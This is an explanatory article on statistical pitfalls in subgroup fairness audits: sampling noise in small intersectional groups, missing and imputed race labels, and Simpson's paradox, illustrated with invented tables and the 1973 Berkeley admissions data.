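# Simpson's paradox and small-sample instability in subgroup fairness audits

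## What a subgroup fairness audit measures

A fairness audit compares how a decision system treats different groups of people. The system may score loan applicants, pick patients for extra care, or guess gender from a photograph. The auditor takes a set of cases with known outcomes, sorts the people into groups, calculates the same few rates for each group and compares them. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, call this a disaggregated evaluation. They avoid the word "audit" because in other industries it means an official examination that also covers procedures and paperwork. Many researchers use "audit" for the measurement alone.

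Audits split people into subgroups because an average can hide a total failure on one group. Barocas and colleagues imagine a test set of 100 people, 90 from one group and 10 from another. A system that gets everyone in the large group right and everyone in the small group wrong has an overall accuracy of 90%. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly requires separate reporting of clinical trial results by race, gender and age.

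A subgroup is any set of people who share one or more attributes, such as women, or women over 80. Auditors who examine many subgroups run into the statistical problems of small samples and Simpson's paradox.

### A worked example

Suppose a hospital uses a model to choose discharged patients for a follow-up care programme. The places should go to people who would otherwise be back in hospital within 30 days. An auditor has records for 450 patients in two groups, with these invented counts:

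| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patient returned, model had referred them | 56 | 5 |
| Patient returned, model had not referred them | 24 | 5 |
| Patient stayed out, model had referred them | 64 | 5 |
| Patient stayed out, model had not referred them | 256 | 35 |
| All patients | 400 | 50 |

Four rates can be calculated from the counts. The gap is the difference between a subgroup's rate and the rate for a comparison group or the whole population.

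| Rate | Group A | Group B | Gap, B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate: referrals among all patients | 120/400 = 30% | 10/50 = 20% | −10 points |
| True positive rate: referrals among those who returned | 56/80 = 70% | 5/10 = 50% | −20 points |
| False positive rate: referrals among those who stayed out | 64/320 = 20% | 5/40 = 12.5% | −7.5 points |
| Accuracy: correct calls among all patients | 312/400 = 78% | 40/50 = 80% | +2 points |

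An audit's findings depend heavily on which rate it compares. The model is slightly more accurate for group B, yet it misses half of the group B patients who returned to hospital. In both groups, four in five patients stayed out of hospital, so a model that referred nobody would be 80% accurate. Accuracy therefore mostly reflects how the model handles patients who never needed the programme.

These gaps do not by themselves show that a model is unfair. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even the best possible model will generally perform unequally across groups whose health or circumstances differ, even with perfectly representative data. For example, suppose every patient has either a 60% or a 10% risk of returning, the model predicts these risks exactly, and the hospital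 refers everyone at 60%. If half of one group is at high risk, the hospital refers 30 of every 35 people who return, or 86%. If only a tenth of another group is at high risk, it refers 6 of every 15, or 40%. The true positive rates differ by 46 points even though the model estimated every patient's risk correctly. Whether that is unfair depends on why the groups differ and what the programme is for, which cannot be determined from the rates alone.

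### Observed rates and true rates

Before interpreting a gap between groups, an auditor needs to know whether it exists outside the sample. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) distinguish a group's true rate, which is the rate across the whole population the data came from, from the rate an auditor observes in the sample. The observed rate equals the true rate plus an error that averages zero over many samples. Group B's observed rate is 20%, but its true rate could be 15% or 28%, and another 50 patients would probably give a different figure.

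Barocas and colleagues distinguish audits of what happened to specific people from audits of what a system tends to do. If the only question is how the model treated these 50 patients, the 20% referral rate is exact, because the model referred 10 of them. Most auditors want to know how the model will treat the next 5,000 patients, and for that purpose 20% is an estimate.

The standard error is the typical distance between an observed rate and the true one. For a proportion p measured on n independent people, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). The standard error of the selection rate is √(0.3 × 0.7/400), or 2.3 percentage points, for group A and √(0.2 × 0.8/50), or 5.7 percentage points, for group B. Because the error shrinks with the square root of n, halving it takes four times as many people.

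The n in that formula is the number of people in the rate's denominator, which is often much smaller than the group. Group B has 50 patients, but its true positive rate is calculated from only the 10 who returned. Its standard error is 16 points, and a different decision about one patient would move the rate by 10 points. Real audits can have similarly small denominators. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) includes true positive rates by race, on diabetes records, for groups with 43 and 31 readmissions. With 31 cases, a rate near 50% has a standard error of 9 points. Those readmissions came from only 38 and 24 patients, and two visits by the same person are not independent cases, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

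The standard error of a gap is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors of the two rates. For the 10-point gap in selection rates, it is 6.1 points. Nearly all of that comes from the small group, so adding patients to group A would barely reduce it. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) makes the general point that a fairness gap is a random variable, and ordinary sampling fluctuation can flip the conclusion of an audit.

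### Intervals, tests and their errors

The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. This gives −22 to +2 points for the selection-rate gap and roughly −53 to +13 points for the true positive rate gap. The second range is unreliable because the approximation behind the 1.96 works badly with ten people. If auditors drew many samples and built an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap. The 95% is not the probability that a particular interval contains it.

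Intervals are useful when an audit has a pass-fail limit. *Same Model, Different People* ran the same models under different numerical settings and checked which verdicts changed. Six of the 17 verdicts whose interval contained the limit of 0.05 changed, compared with none of the 43 whose interval excluded it. This result is at most suggestive, because the researchers made the split after the fact and many of the verdicts share records. It fits the idea that a verdict that sampling noise could change is also fragile to other disturbances.

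A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that the true gap is zero. In the hospital example, the null hypothesis is that the model refers both populations at the same rate. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption of the calculation held. Here it is about 0.10. Auditors conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is 0.05 or less, so this gap is not significant.

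A large p-value means only that the data are not unusual under the null hypothesis, and other hypotheses may fit the same data just as well. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists inferring no effect from a large p-value among 25 common misreadings. The hospital's result therefore does not show that its model passed. The estimate of −10 is midway between 0 and −20, so the data are as compatible with a true gap of 20 points against group B as with no gap.

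Experts have these confusions too. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies covering more than 15,000 people and found persistent misreadings in every group, including statisticians and people who teach research methods.

A test makes a Type I error if it flags the hospital's model when the true selection rates are equal, and a Type II error if it clears the model when they differ. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the results of ignoring estimation error as false alarms and missed harms. The 0.05 threshold limits the rate of Type I errors to about one in twenty for a single test, but it doesn't directly control the rate of Type II errors.

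A test's power is the chance that it detects a gap of a given size when the gap exists. If the true referral rates were 30% in group A and 20% in group B, an audit with 400 patients from group A and 50 from group B would reach significance only about 37% of the time. Most such audits would miss a gap that cuts group B's referrals by a third. In *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025), one heart-ultrasound model appeared to work better on white patients than on Black or Asian patients, but the samples of everyone except white patients were too small for the difference to reach significance. That result is very little evidence about whether the model is fair, so it should not reassure anyone.

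### Why auditors combine attributes

Checking one attribute at a time, such as sex and then race, keeps the samples larger. The best-known argument for also checking combinations of attributes comes from law. Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, examined a suit that five Black women brought against General Motors over layoffs by seniority. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs. The court found no sex discrimination because General Motors had been hiring white women throughout. It directed the race claim towards a separate case and refused to let the plaintiffs combine the two claims. Crenshaw argued that discrimination against Black women can be invisible both in figures for women and in figures for Black people.

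Buyl and De Bie (2022), in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness*, construct a toy model that looks fair by gender and by skin tone but is unfair to particular combinations of the two. For example, suppose there are four equally large groups, and a model selects 70% of lighter-skinned women and darker-skinned men but 30% of lighter-skinned men and darker-skinned women. The selection rate is then 50% for women, men, lighter-skinned people and darker-skinned people. The disparity appears only in the intersectional subgroups, which are defined by two or more attributes together.

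*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) made subgroup audits standard in machine learning. It tested gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ on photographs of 1,270 parliamentarians from three African and three European countries. Overall accuracy ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%, but the error rate was between 20.8% and 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the sample, or about 270 people, so the standard error on their rates is below 3 percentage points and chance does not explain gaps this large. Buolamwini and Gebru deliberately sampled enough darker-skinned women to measure these rates, because they were only a small fraction of the faces in Adience, an existing benchmark.

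*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) reports that the vendors substantially reduced the gaps after publication. However, *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) found that two of three gender classifiers did worst on Black women when tested on AI-generated faces, with accuracy between 32.5% and 58.5%. The third classifier's accuracy was at least 95.5% for women of every race tested.

Crenshaw's article also includes an early example of how combining attributes can weaken statistical evidence. In a suit against Hughes Helicopter, the court would not let a Black woman represent all women or all Black employees, so she had to prove her case with figures for Black women alone. Promoting just two of them to supervisor would have brought the numbers up to what the court expected from an even-handed process. The court declined to infer discrimination from so small a shortfall, which would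 also have been hard to distinguish statistically from chance.

### Two separate problems

The difficulty in the Hughes case was sampling noise, which shrinks as the number of people grows. With a hundred times as many patients in the same proportions, the standard error of the hospital's selection-rate gap would fall from 6.1 points to 0.6, and chance could not plausibly explain a 10-point gap.

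Simpson's paradox, usually called a reversal in this setting, is a different problem. It occurs when a comparison between groups goes one way in the combined data and the other way inside every stratum. A stratum is a slice of the data within which the auditor compares the groups, such as a single university department. Buyl and De Bie recall a near-reversal at the University of California, Berkeley, which admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants in autumn 1973. Women had the higher admission rate in most of the departments Buyl and De Bie list, but their overall rate was lower because they applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Multiplying every count by a hundred would leave all these percentages unchanged. A small sample can produce a reversal by chance, which more data will remove, but a reversal in the true rates persists at any sample size.

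## How combining attributes leaves groups with few members

Every attribute added to an audit multiplies the number of groups, while the number of people stays the same. Sampling noise is therefore much worse in an intersectional audit than in one that checks race and gender separately.

### Counting the groups

A cell is a subgroup whose members share the same value for every attribute in the audit, so each person belongs to exactly one. The number of cells is the product of the number of values each attribute has. Herlihy and colleagues test their methods on hospital records of diabetes patients, using four racial categories, four age bands and two genders. This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 cells, such as Hispanic women over 80.

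Other subgroups don't specify every attribute. "Women over 80", for example, includes every race. An auditor can include these in the count by giving each attribute an extra value, "any", and subtracting one for the combination that is "any" throughout, which is the whole population. The total is (k₁ + 1)(k₂ + 1)… − 1, or 5 × 5 × 3 − 1 = 74 subgroups for the diabetes data. Each extra yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of cells and roughly triples the number of subgroups, so ten such attributes alone produce 1,024 cells and 59,048 subgroups.

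In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) estimate that a European audit could need 2,592 groups. They assume three yes-or-no attributes, a three-valued gender attribute, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or localities (2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 9 × 12). Each of these groups specifies a value for all six attributes, and also counting groups that leave some unspecified would raise the total to 14,039. The estimate of 2,592 is probably low, since it omits age and Europe has more than nine ethnic groups. Even with only 2,592 groups, an audit of 5,000 people would average fewer than two per group. Enlarging the audit is expensive because someone has to establish the correct outcome for each new case.

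### Why the average cell size misleads

The diabetes evaluation set has 5,000 patients in 32 cells, an average of 156 per cell, but a quarter of the cells have fewer than 10 patients and nearly half have fewer than 25. The set includes 2,689 women, of whom 620 are over 80, and only 6 of those are Hispanic.

Combining attributes produces groups of uneven size because the values of each attribute have unequal shares, and these shares multiply when the attributes are unrelated. Suppose an audit of 5,000 people uses three unrelated yes-or-no attributes, and 10% of people are in the minority on each. The eight groups average 625 people, but the largest has 0.9³ of the sample, or 3,645 people, and the smallest has 0.1³, or 5. If the attributes are related, the smallest group can be larger or smaller than 5.

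The Adult dataset, a standard benchmark for predicting who earns over $50,000, has 48,842 records from a 1994 US census database. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, set aside 30% of it for testing. White people make up 86% of that test set, and people classed as "American Indian and Eskimo" make up 0.9%, or about 130 people. The largest of eight age bands has 27% of the people, and the smallest, those over 85, has 0.1%, or about 15. Combining five races with eight age bands makes 40 groups with an average of 366 people, but if race and age were unrelated, the expected number of American Indian and Eskimo people over 85 would be 0.13. Lum and colleagues report that many of the dataset's race-and-age groups contain only one person.

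If a group's true rate is 20%, the standard error of its observed rate is about 16 percentage points with 6 people, 8 points with 25 and 0.8 points with 2,500. With 6 people, the usual 95% interval around an estimate of 20% runs from below zero to 52%. At its current proportions, the diabetes sample would need about two million patients to include 2,500 Hispanic women over 80. Recruiting extra people from a rare group, as Buolamwini and Gebru did for darker-skinned women, is far cheaper if the auditor can identify them.

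Checking for a reversal requires an auditor to compare groups within strata, which shrinks the groups again. *Robust inference for risk heterogeneity under group imbalance* (2026) gives counts from a large US intensive-care database with 37,043 white and 522 Asian patients. Among patients with cardiac arrest, 2,968 are white and 27 are Asian.

### Rates that use only part of a group

The problem is worse for true positive rates, which have smaller denominators. If one patient in five returned to hospital, as in the invented example, only about one of the six Hispanic women over 80 would count towards the rate. If exactly one returned, the observed rate could only be 0% or 100%. There is also a 26% chance that none returned, which would leave the rate undefined because its denominator would be zero.

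*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), which proposes a training method that discounts gaps too uncertain to distinguish from noise, reports subgroup sizes for the Adult data. The researchers trained models on 4,522 people, a tenth of the usable records, and formed subgroups by race, sex, age band and whether a person's native country was the US. About 228 of the 269 possible subgroups had at least two members. They report 19.9 training examples per subgroup, but only 4.9 with a positive outcome, because just a quarter of the people earned over $50,000.

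Those two figures are totals divided by the number of subgroups, so they do not represent typical group sizes. The subgroups overlap, and each person belongs to 15 of them, so the average subgroup has about 300 members. Broad subgroups such as "all men" account for most of that average. The test results show the shortage of data better. The researchers tested on the other nine-tenths of the records, about 40,700 people, but could calculate a gap in true positive rates for only about 221 of 256 subgroups.

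Counting rows instead of people can hide how small a group is. Herlihy and colleagues study speech recognition using 4,282 audio snippets from only 105 speakers. Split by race and gender, each cell has an average of about 1,070 snippets but only 26 speakers. If each speaker's snippets all had the same error rate, and every speaker contributed equally, the standard error would be more than six times the figure for 4,282 independent snippets. The actual increase is probably smaller, since a system's accuracy varies from one snippet to the next.

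### Dropping small groups

Many researchers exclude small groups, and their cutoffs vary widely. *From prediction to practice*, which tests models that predict organ damage from chemotherapy, omits subgroups with fewer than 10 records. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, uses a minimum of 25. Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022), in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, recommend evaluating at the finest level possible, but one of their case studies keeps only groups with at least 300 people, including at least 30 with each outcome.

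In the diabetes data, a cutoff of 25 would remove nearly half of the cells but fewer than 5% of the patients. The audit would still seem to cover almost everyone, but it could not detect even a total failure in any of the removed cells. Lum and colleagues warn that such exclusions may further marginalise already marginalised people.

*Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) presents a training method that equalises predictions only across subgroups that are not too small, on the grounds that fairness in a tiny sample does not guarantee fairness in the population. This is a good reason not to force a model to fit a handful of people, but a weaker reason to omit them from an audit, because the same uncertainty means nobody knows whether the model treats them fairly. Wang and colleagues suggest publishing the small group's result with error bars, alongside the result for a larger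 group that contains it, which at least lets readers see the uncertainty.

A cutoff of 25 people doesn't remove much of the noise either. The median cell Tomar kept had 161 people, yet the worst-off cell differed in 58% of comparisons between two runs of the same audit with different random seeds, which also changed the sampled records.

### Merging small groups

Merging small groups keeps everyone in the audit, but the merged rate is an average weighted by group size, so it can hide a low rate in a smaller group. Suppose an "other" category combines 40 people from one group and 10 from another, and a model selects 14 from the first and none from the second. The category's selection rate is 28%, close to the 30% rate for everyone else.

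The contents of "other" also change from one dataset to the next. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), the "other" category for one set of hospital records combines Native American and Pacific Islander patients with those who declined to answer or whose race is unknown. For MIMIC-III, an intensive-care database, it includes Asian and Hispanic patients. Sometimes the label hides a fairly specific group. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that 97% of people who ticked "Other" for race in the 2000 US census also ticked "Hispanic" for origin.

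Merging groups before training can change the model as well as the audit. *From prediction to practice* compares a model trained on detailed subgroups, such as individual ethnicities, with one trained on broader groups. Overall performance was nearly identical, but the detailed version did better for women and for Indian and Pakistani patients, and the broader version did better for men and older patients.

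Wang and colleagues trained several algorithms with Asian and Pacific Islander people labelled as one group, two groups or more than ten, and always measured gaps between the most detailed groups. The most detailed training labels did not always give the smallest gaps, possibly because models overfit when groups are small. Developers can therefore merge groups for training and still evaluate them separately.

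### Missing labels

All of these counts assume that the auditor knows everyone's attributes. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* describes a kidney-injury dataset of 20,413 patients that includes 1,584 Black, 731 Hispanic and 508 Asian patients. Another 2,237 have no known ethnicity, more than in any of the minority groups. If one in five of those were Asian, the count of 508 would leave out almost half of the dataset's Asian patients.

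The gaps in the records are often not random. Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, note that self-reported race, the best available source, is frequently missing from health data in ways that differ between patients. Deleting the unlabelled records, as Herlihy and colleagues did, makes small groups smaller. It also biases a group's rate if the model's results differ between labelled and unlabelled members, and collecting more records with the same gaps will not remove that bias.

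Tomar simulated unequal label loss by keeping a set share of the labels in the largest cell and a quarter of that share in every other cell. If the largest cell keeps half its labels, a cell of 24 people is left with 3. Hiding labels changed which bias-reduction method the audit recommended in 37% of comparisons, compared with 54% when Tomar reran the audit with complete labels and a new seed. Tomar hid labels only from the methods and evaluated the results with the complete labels, so this result is not evidence that missing labels do little harm to measurement.

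### Guessed labels

Auditors who lack race data often estimate people's race. A common US method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines a person's surname with the racial make-up of their neighbourhood to produce a probability for each of six racial categories. *STRATA* (2025) reports that BISG has an error rate of 15.1% on Florida voter records.

When a group is small, even a low error rate can mean that most people labelled as members don't belong to it. Suppose 200 people in a population of 10,000 belong to a group, and a method correctly labels 160 of them but also wrongly labels 2% of everyone else, or 196 people, as members. Almost 98% of the population is labelled correctly, but only 160 of the 356 people labelled as members belong to the group. If the errors are unrelated to how the model treats people, a true gap of 20 points between the group and everyone else would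 be measured as about 9 points.

*ℓBISG* (2026) proves a general version of this result. If names are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same area, assigning everyone their most likely race shrinks the measured gap in each area towards zero, in proportion to the misclassification rate, even if the underlying probabilities are exactly right. The practice also tends to undercount small groups, because a rare category is seldom the most likely one for any individual. *Addressing discretization-induced bias in demographic prediction* warns that using more and smaller categories makes the undercount worse.

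Guessed labels can also exaggerate a gap. According to *STRATA*, BISG often mislabels members of racial minorities as white if they live in affluent neighbourhoods. In a lending audit, this would leave mostly poorer people in the minority groups, making those groups' approval rates look lower than they are. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) notes that studies using BISG often overestimate disparities, and that the results depend heavily on arbitrary choices such as the minimum probability for assigning a label.

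Auditors can avoid some of this error by keeping the probabilities. Someone with a 70% chance of being Black then counts as 0.7 of a person in the rate for Black patients. *ℓBISG* reports that, in a test on voter records, this cut the average error in estimated racial shares from 2.3 to 1.0 percentage points. The weighted rates can still be wrong. Wastvedt and colleagues show that the bias in a weighted true positive rate depends on how accurate the probabilities are among two sets of people with the outcome: those the model caught and those it missed. A method that is accurate on average may be inaccurate for either set.

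BISG puts Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders in one category, so auditors who rely on it cannot examine the two groups separately, whatever the weighting or sample size. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) adds that the estimates are reportedly less accurate for younger people, which would make cells that combine race with youth especially unreliable.

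## How overall and subgroup rates can point in opposite directions

Reversals can mislead an auditor who has large groups and complete labels. Suppose a university uses a model to screen applicants to two programmes, one easy to get into and one hard. These invented counts cover 100 applicants from each of two groups:

| | Group A accepted | Group B accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Easy programme | 60 of 80 (75%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
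| Hard programme | 4 of 20 (20%) | 20 of 80 (25%) |
| Both programmes | 64 of 100 (64%) | 36 of 100 (36%) |

This is a reversal because Group B does better in each programme but much worse overall. The strata here are the two programmes, but a reversal can involve any number of strata. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, define a reversal for patients of K types, where K may be so large that each type is close to an individual profile. In an intersectional audit, a second protected attribute often defines the strata, as when an auditor compares racial groups within age bands.

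Most people don't expect overall and subgroup rates to be able to point in opposite directions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) describes a survey that asked university students whether an ordering that holds in both subpopulations must also hold in the whole population. Only 12% correctly said that it need not.

### Overall rates are weighted averages

A group's mix is the share of its members in each stratum. Group A's mix is 80% easy and 20% hard, and group B's is the other way round. If a group has shares w₁, w₂ and so on, and acceptance rates r₁, r₂ and so on, then

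overall rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

Each term is the number of people accepted in one stratum divided by the size of the whole group, so the terms add up to the group's overall acceptance rate. This rate is 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 20% = 64% for group A and 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 25% = 36% for group B.

A group's overall acceptance rate depends on its acceptance rate in each programme and on which programme its members apply to. Group A's overall rate is high because most of its members applied to the programme that accepts most applicants.

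### Why equal mixes rule out a reversal

Suppose both groups have the same mix. Write a₁, a₂ and so on for group A's rates and b₁, b₂ and so on for group B's. Subtracting one overall rate from the other gives

overall gap = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + …

The shares are never negative and sum to one, so the overall gap is a weighted average of the stratum gaps and lies between the smallest and the largest of them. If group B is ahead in every stratum, every stratum gap is negative, so the overall gap is negative and group B is also ahead overall.

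A reversal therefore requires the groups to be distributed differently across the strata, with the group that does worse within the strata concentrated in those with high rates. The imbalance can be small. In the example, group A's overall rate is 20% plus 55 percentage points times the share of the group that chose the easy programme, and group B's is 25% plus 55 points times its own share. Group A has the higher overall rate when its share exceeds group B's by more than one-eleventh, or about 9 points. If 55% of group A and 45% of group B chose the easy programme, group A would lead by 50.25% to 49.75%.

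The rates must also differ enough between strata. A group's overall rate always lies between its lowest and highest stratum rates, so if group B's worst rate is above group A's best, no mix can put group A ahead overall. If the ranges overlap, some mix will put group A ahead, such as one with nearly all of group A in its best stratum and nearly all of group B in its worst.

In a large clinical trial, random assignment gives the treated and untreated patients roughly the same mix of ages, sexes and other characteristics, which protects the trial from reversals. Auditors can't randomly assign people to a race or a gender, so they have to expect the groups they compare to have different mixes.

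The identity also holds for the other rates in an audit, but the mix has to describe the people in the rate's denominator. Suppose a hospital has two wards, each with 100 patients from group A and 100 from group B. In group A, 40 patients return from the first ward and 10 from the second. In group B, 10 return from the first and 40 from the second. The mixes of returning patients are then 80/20 and 20/80, even though the groups use the wards equally. If the model had referred 30 of the 40 and 2 of the 10 in group A, and 8 of the 10 and 10 of the 40 in group B, the true positive rates would be the same as the acceptance rates in the university example, including the reversal. An auditor who checked only how many patients each group had in each ward would have no reason to expect the reversal.

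### Splitting a gap into rates and mix

Group A's overall rate is 28 points higher than group B's. To see where the gap comes from, an auditor can calculate the rate group B would have with group A's mix, which is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 25% = 69%. The gap then splits into two parts:

- Group A's actual 64% is 5 points below that 69%. The mixes are now the same, so this part comes entirely from the acceptance rates within the programmes.
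- The 69% is 33 points above group B's actual 36%. The acceptance rates are the same in both figures, so this part comes entirely from the mix.

The two parts sum to the gap (−5 + 33 = 28). In general, the first part is A's share times the difference in rates, summed over strata, and the second is the difference in shares times B's rate, also summed over strata. Demographers call this a Kitagawa decomposition.

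An auditor could equally well use group B's mix for the first part and group A's rates for the second. The answer here would be the same, because group B leads by 5 points in both programmes. When the lead varies between strata, the two answers generally differ, sometimes by a lot.

A related method, standardisation, applies the same mix of programmes to both groups. With half of each group in each programme, group A's rate would be 47.5% and group B's 52.5%. These rates are hypothetical and depend on the mix the auditor picks. If one group has the higher rate in every stratum, the choice of mix can change only the size of its standardised lead, but if different groups lead in different strata, it can also determine which group has the higher standardised rate.

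### The Berkeley admissions data

The Berkeley figures above come from *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* by Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975). The university had 8,442 male and 4,321 female applicants. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) gives more precise admission rates of 44.3% for men and 34.6% for women. The gap is more than ten standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

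According to some retellings, including *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025) and *The quantification of Simpsons paradox and other contributions to contingency table theory* (2021), the university was sued over these figures. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020), citing a newspaper article on the study's origins, reports instead that an associate dean feared the university might be sued.

Each department made its own admissions decisions. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) counts 101 departments and interdepartmental majors. Bickel and colleagues could compare men and women in only 85 of them, because in the other 16 either no women had applied or nobody had been turned down. Four of the 85 admitted significantly fewer women than expected, and six admitted significantly fewer men. Some of these ten are probably false alarms, since 85 tests at the 0.05 level would flag about four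 departments even if none of them favoured either sex. Bickel and colleagues also pooled the departments, allowing for their different rejection rates, and found a small but statistically significant bias in favour of women.

Men and women applied to very different mixes of departments. Staab, Stalla-Bourdillon and Carmichael (2016), in *Observing and Recommending from a Social Web with Biases*, note that women made up only 2% of applicants to mechanical engineering. Engineering departments admitted a relatively large share of their applicants, while departments popular with women, such as English, rejected most of theirs.

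Most textbooks teach the case from a smaller table, which covers the six largest departments and a little over a third of the applicants. The university removed the departments' names. These are the counts in *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), with percentages added:

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 512 of 825 (62%) | 89 of 108 (82%) |
| B | 353 of 560 (63%) | 17 of 25 (68%) |
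| C | 120 of 325 (37%) | 202 of 593 (34%) |
| D | 138 of 417 (33%) | 131 of 375 (35%) |
| E | 53 of 191 (28%) | 94 of 393 (24%) |
| F | 22 of 373 (6%) | 24 of 341 (7%) |
| All six | 1,198 of 2,691 (45%) | 557 of 1,835 (30%) |

The two sets of figures are easy to confuse because the men's rate is almost the same in both. The women's rate differs, so the gap is about 10 points across the university and 14 points in these six departments.

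Men had higher admission rates in departments C and E, so this is only a near-reversal. The difference in where men and women applied still explains the overall gap. About 51% of the men and 7% of the women applied to department A or B, which both admitted more than 60% of their applicants.

In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998) standardise the admission rates for men and women by weighting the rate in each major by its total number of applicants. The standardised rates are 39% for men and 43% for women, whereas the overall rate is higher for men.

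Nearly all of that 4-point lead comes from department A. Without it, the standardised rates are 32.7% for men and 32.8% for women. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* attributes the differences within departments to chance and points out that few women applied to department A. That explanation doesn't work for department A, where the 20-point difference is about five standard errors. The admission counts don't show whether the department favoured women or the women who applied there were unusually strong candidates. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* suggests that women who applied to engineering schools in 1973 may have been unusually strong candidates.

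Splitting the 14.2-point gap shows how much the choice of mix can matter:

| Mix used to compare rates | Part from department rates | Part from mix |
|---|---|---|
| Men's | −7.1 points | +21.3 points |
| Women's | −0.1 points | +14.3 points |

In both versions, the department mix accounts for all of the men's advantage. The versions differ on whether the departments favoured women, because department A has 31% of the weight in the men's mix and only 6% in the women's. An auditor would conclude from the first row alone that women had a substantial advantage within departments, but from the second alone that they had practically none.

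*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* proposes a variant of standardisation for European discrimination cases, called conditional demographic disparity, which compares a group's share of the people admitted with its share of those rejected. In the six departments combined, women were 32% of those admitted and 46% of those rejected, which makes the university appear to disadvantage women. The proposed method calculates both shares within each department, then averages them, weighting each department by its number of applicants. This gives 42% of those admitted and 40% of those rejected. The article prefers such figures to significance tests because a court can see from them how large a disparity is, but says they can't establish whether it is illegal. The arithmetic also doesn't show whether adjusting for department is reasonable.

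Complete reversals occur in real data. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, a larger share of people with confirmed infections died in Italy than in China, yet within every age group the share was larger in China. Italy's confirmed cases included far more old people.

### History and weaker forms

Karl Pearson described the effect in 1899 and Udny Yule in 1903, both while studying how combining different populations can create misleading associations. Edward Simpson published a short paper on it in 1951, and Colin Blyth named the paradox after him in 1972.

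In Simpson's own example, the treatment's advantage disappeared in the combined data rather than reversing. In his table, 8 of 13 treated men had a successful outcome, compared with 4 of 7 untreated men. Among women, the figures were 12 of 27 treated and 2 of 5 untreated. The success rate was therefore slightly higher with treatment within each sex, but exactly 50% with or without it overall. A 1934 logic textbook by Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel had already included a full reversal as an exercise.

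The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats several such patterns as varieties of the paradox. All of them can affect an audit, and small changes to the university example would produce them.

The combined data can show a gap between groups even when there is none within any programme, a form of the paradox that Yule discussed. If the model accepted 75% of each group's applicants to the easy programme and 20% to the hard one, the original mixes would still give group A an overall rate of 64% and group B 31%.

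The combined data can also exaggerate a gap without changing its direction. Suppose the groups swapped acceptance rates, so that group A led by 80% to 75% in the easy programme and by 25% to 20% in the hard one. Group A's overall rate would then be 69% and group B's 31%. An auditor who looked only at the totals would be right about which group does better, but would report a gap of 38 points when the gap within each programme is 5 points. I. J. Good and Yashaswini Mittal studied the most general form of this effect, in which the overall association is stronger or weaker than in any stratum, and called it the amalgamation paradox.

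When two groups apply to programmes in the same proportions, the overall difference or ratio between their acceptance rates stays within the range of the programme-level values, but the overall odds ratio may not. The odds of acceptance are the number of people accepted for each person rejected, and the odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's. Suppose half of each group applies to each of two programmes. Group A's acceptance rates are 90% and 50%, and group B's are 50% and 10%. The odds ratio is 9 in both programmes, but the overall rates of 70% and 30% give an odds ratio of about 5.4. The difference in rates is 40 points in each programme and overall. An odds ratio that shrinks when an auditor combines strata is therefore not evidence that the groups have different mixes.

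Full reversals are probably uncommon. In simulations by Marios Pavlides and Michael Perlman, fewer than 3% of randomly generated tables with two strata contained one. This is a weak guide to real audits, where the mixes are not random and an auditor can divide the data by many attributes. Dividing the strata further can reverse a comparison again, because each stratum's rate is itself a weighted average of the rates inside it.

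### Cancellation is not a reversal

Comparisons of broad groups can also hide unfairness when the mixes are equal, as in the earlier example of a model that looked fair by gender and by skin tone. In an extreme version, a model accepts every Black man and every white woman, and rejects every Black woman and every white man. If the four cells are the same size, the acceptance rates are:

| | Men | Women | Both |
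|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White applicants | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| All applicants | 50% | 50% | 50% |

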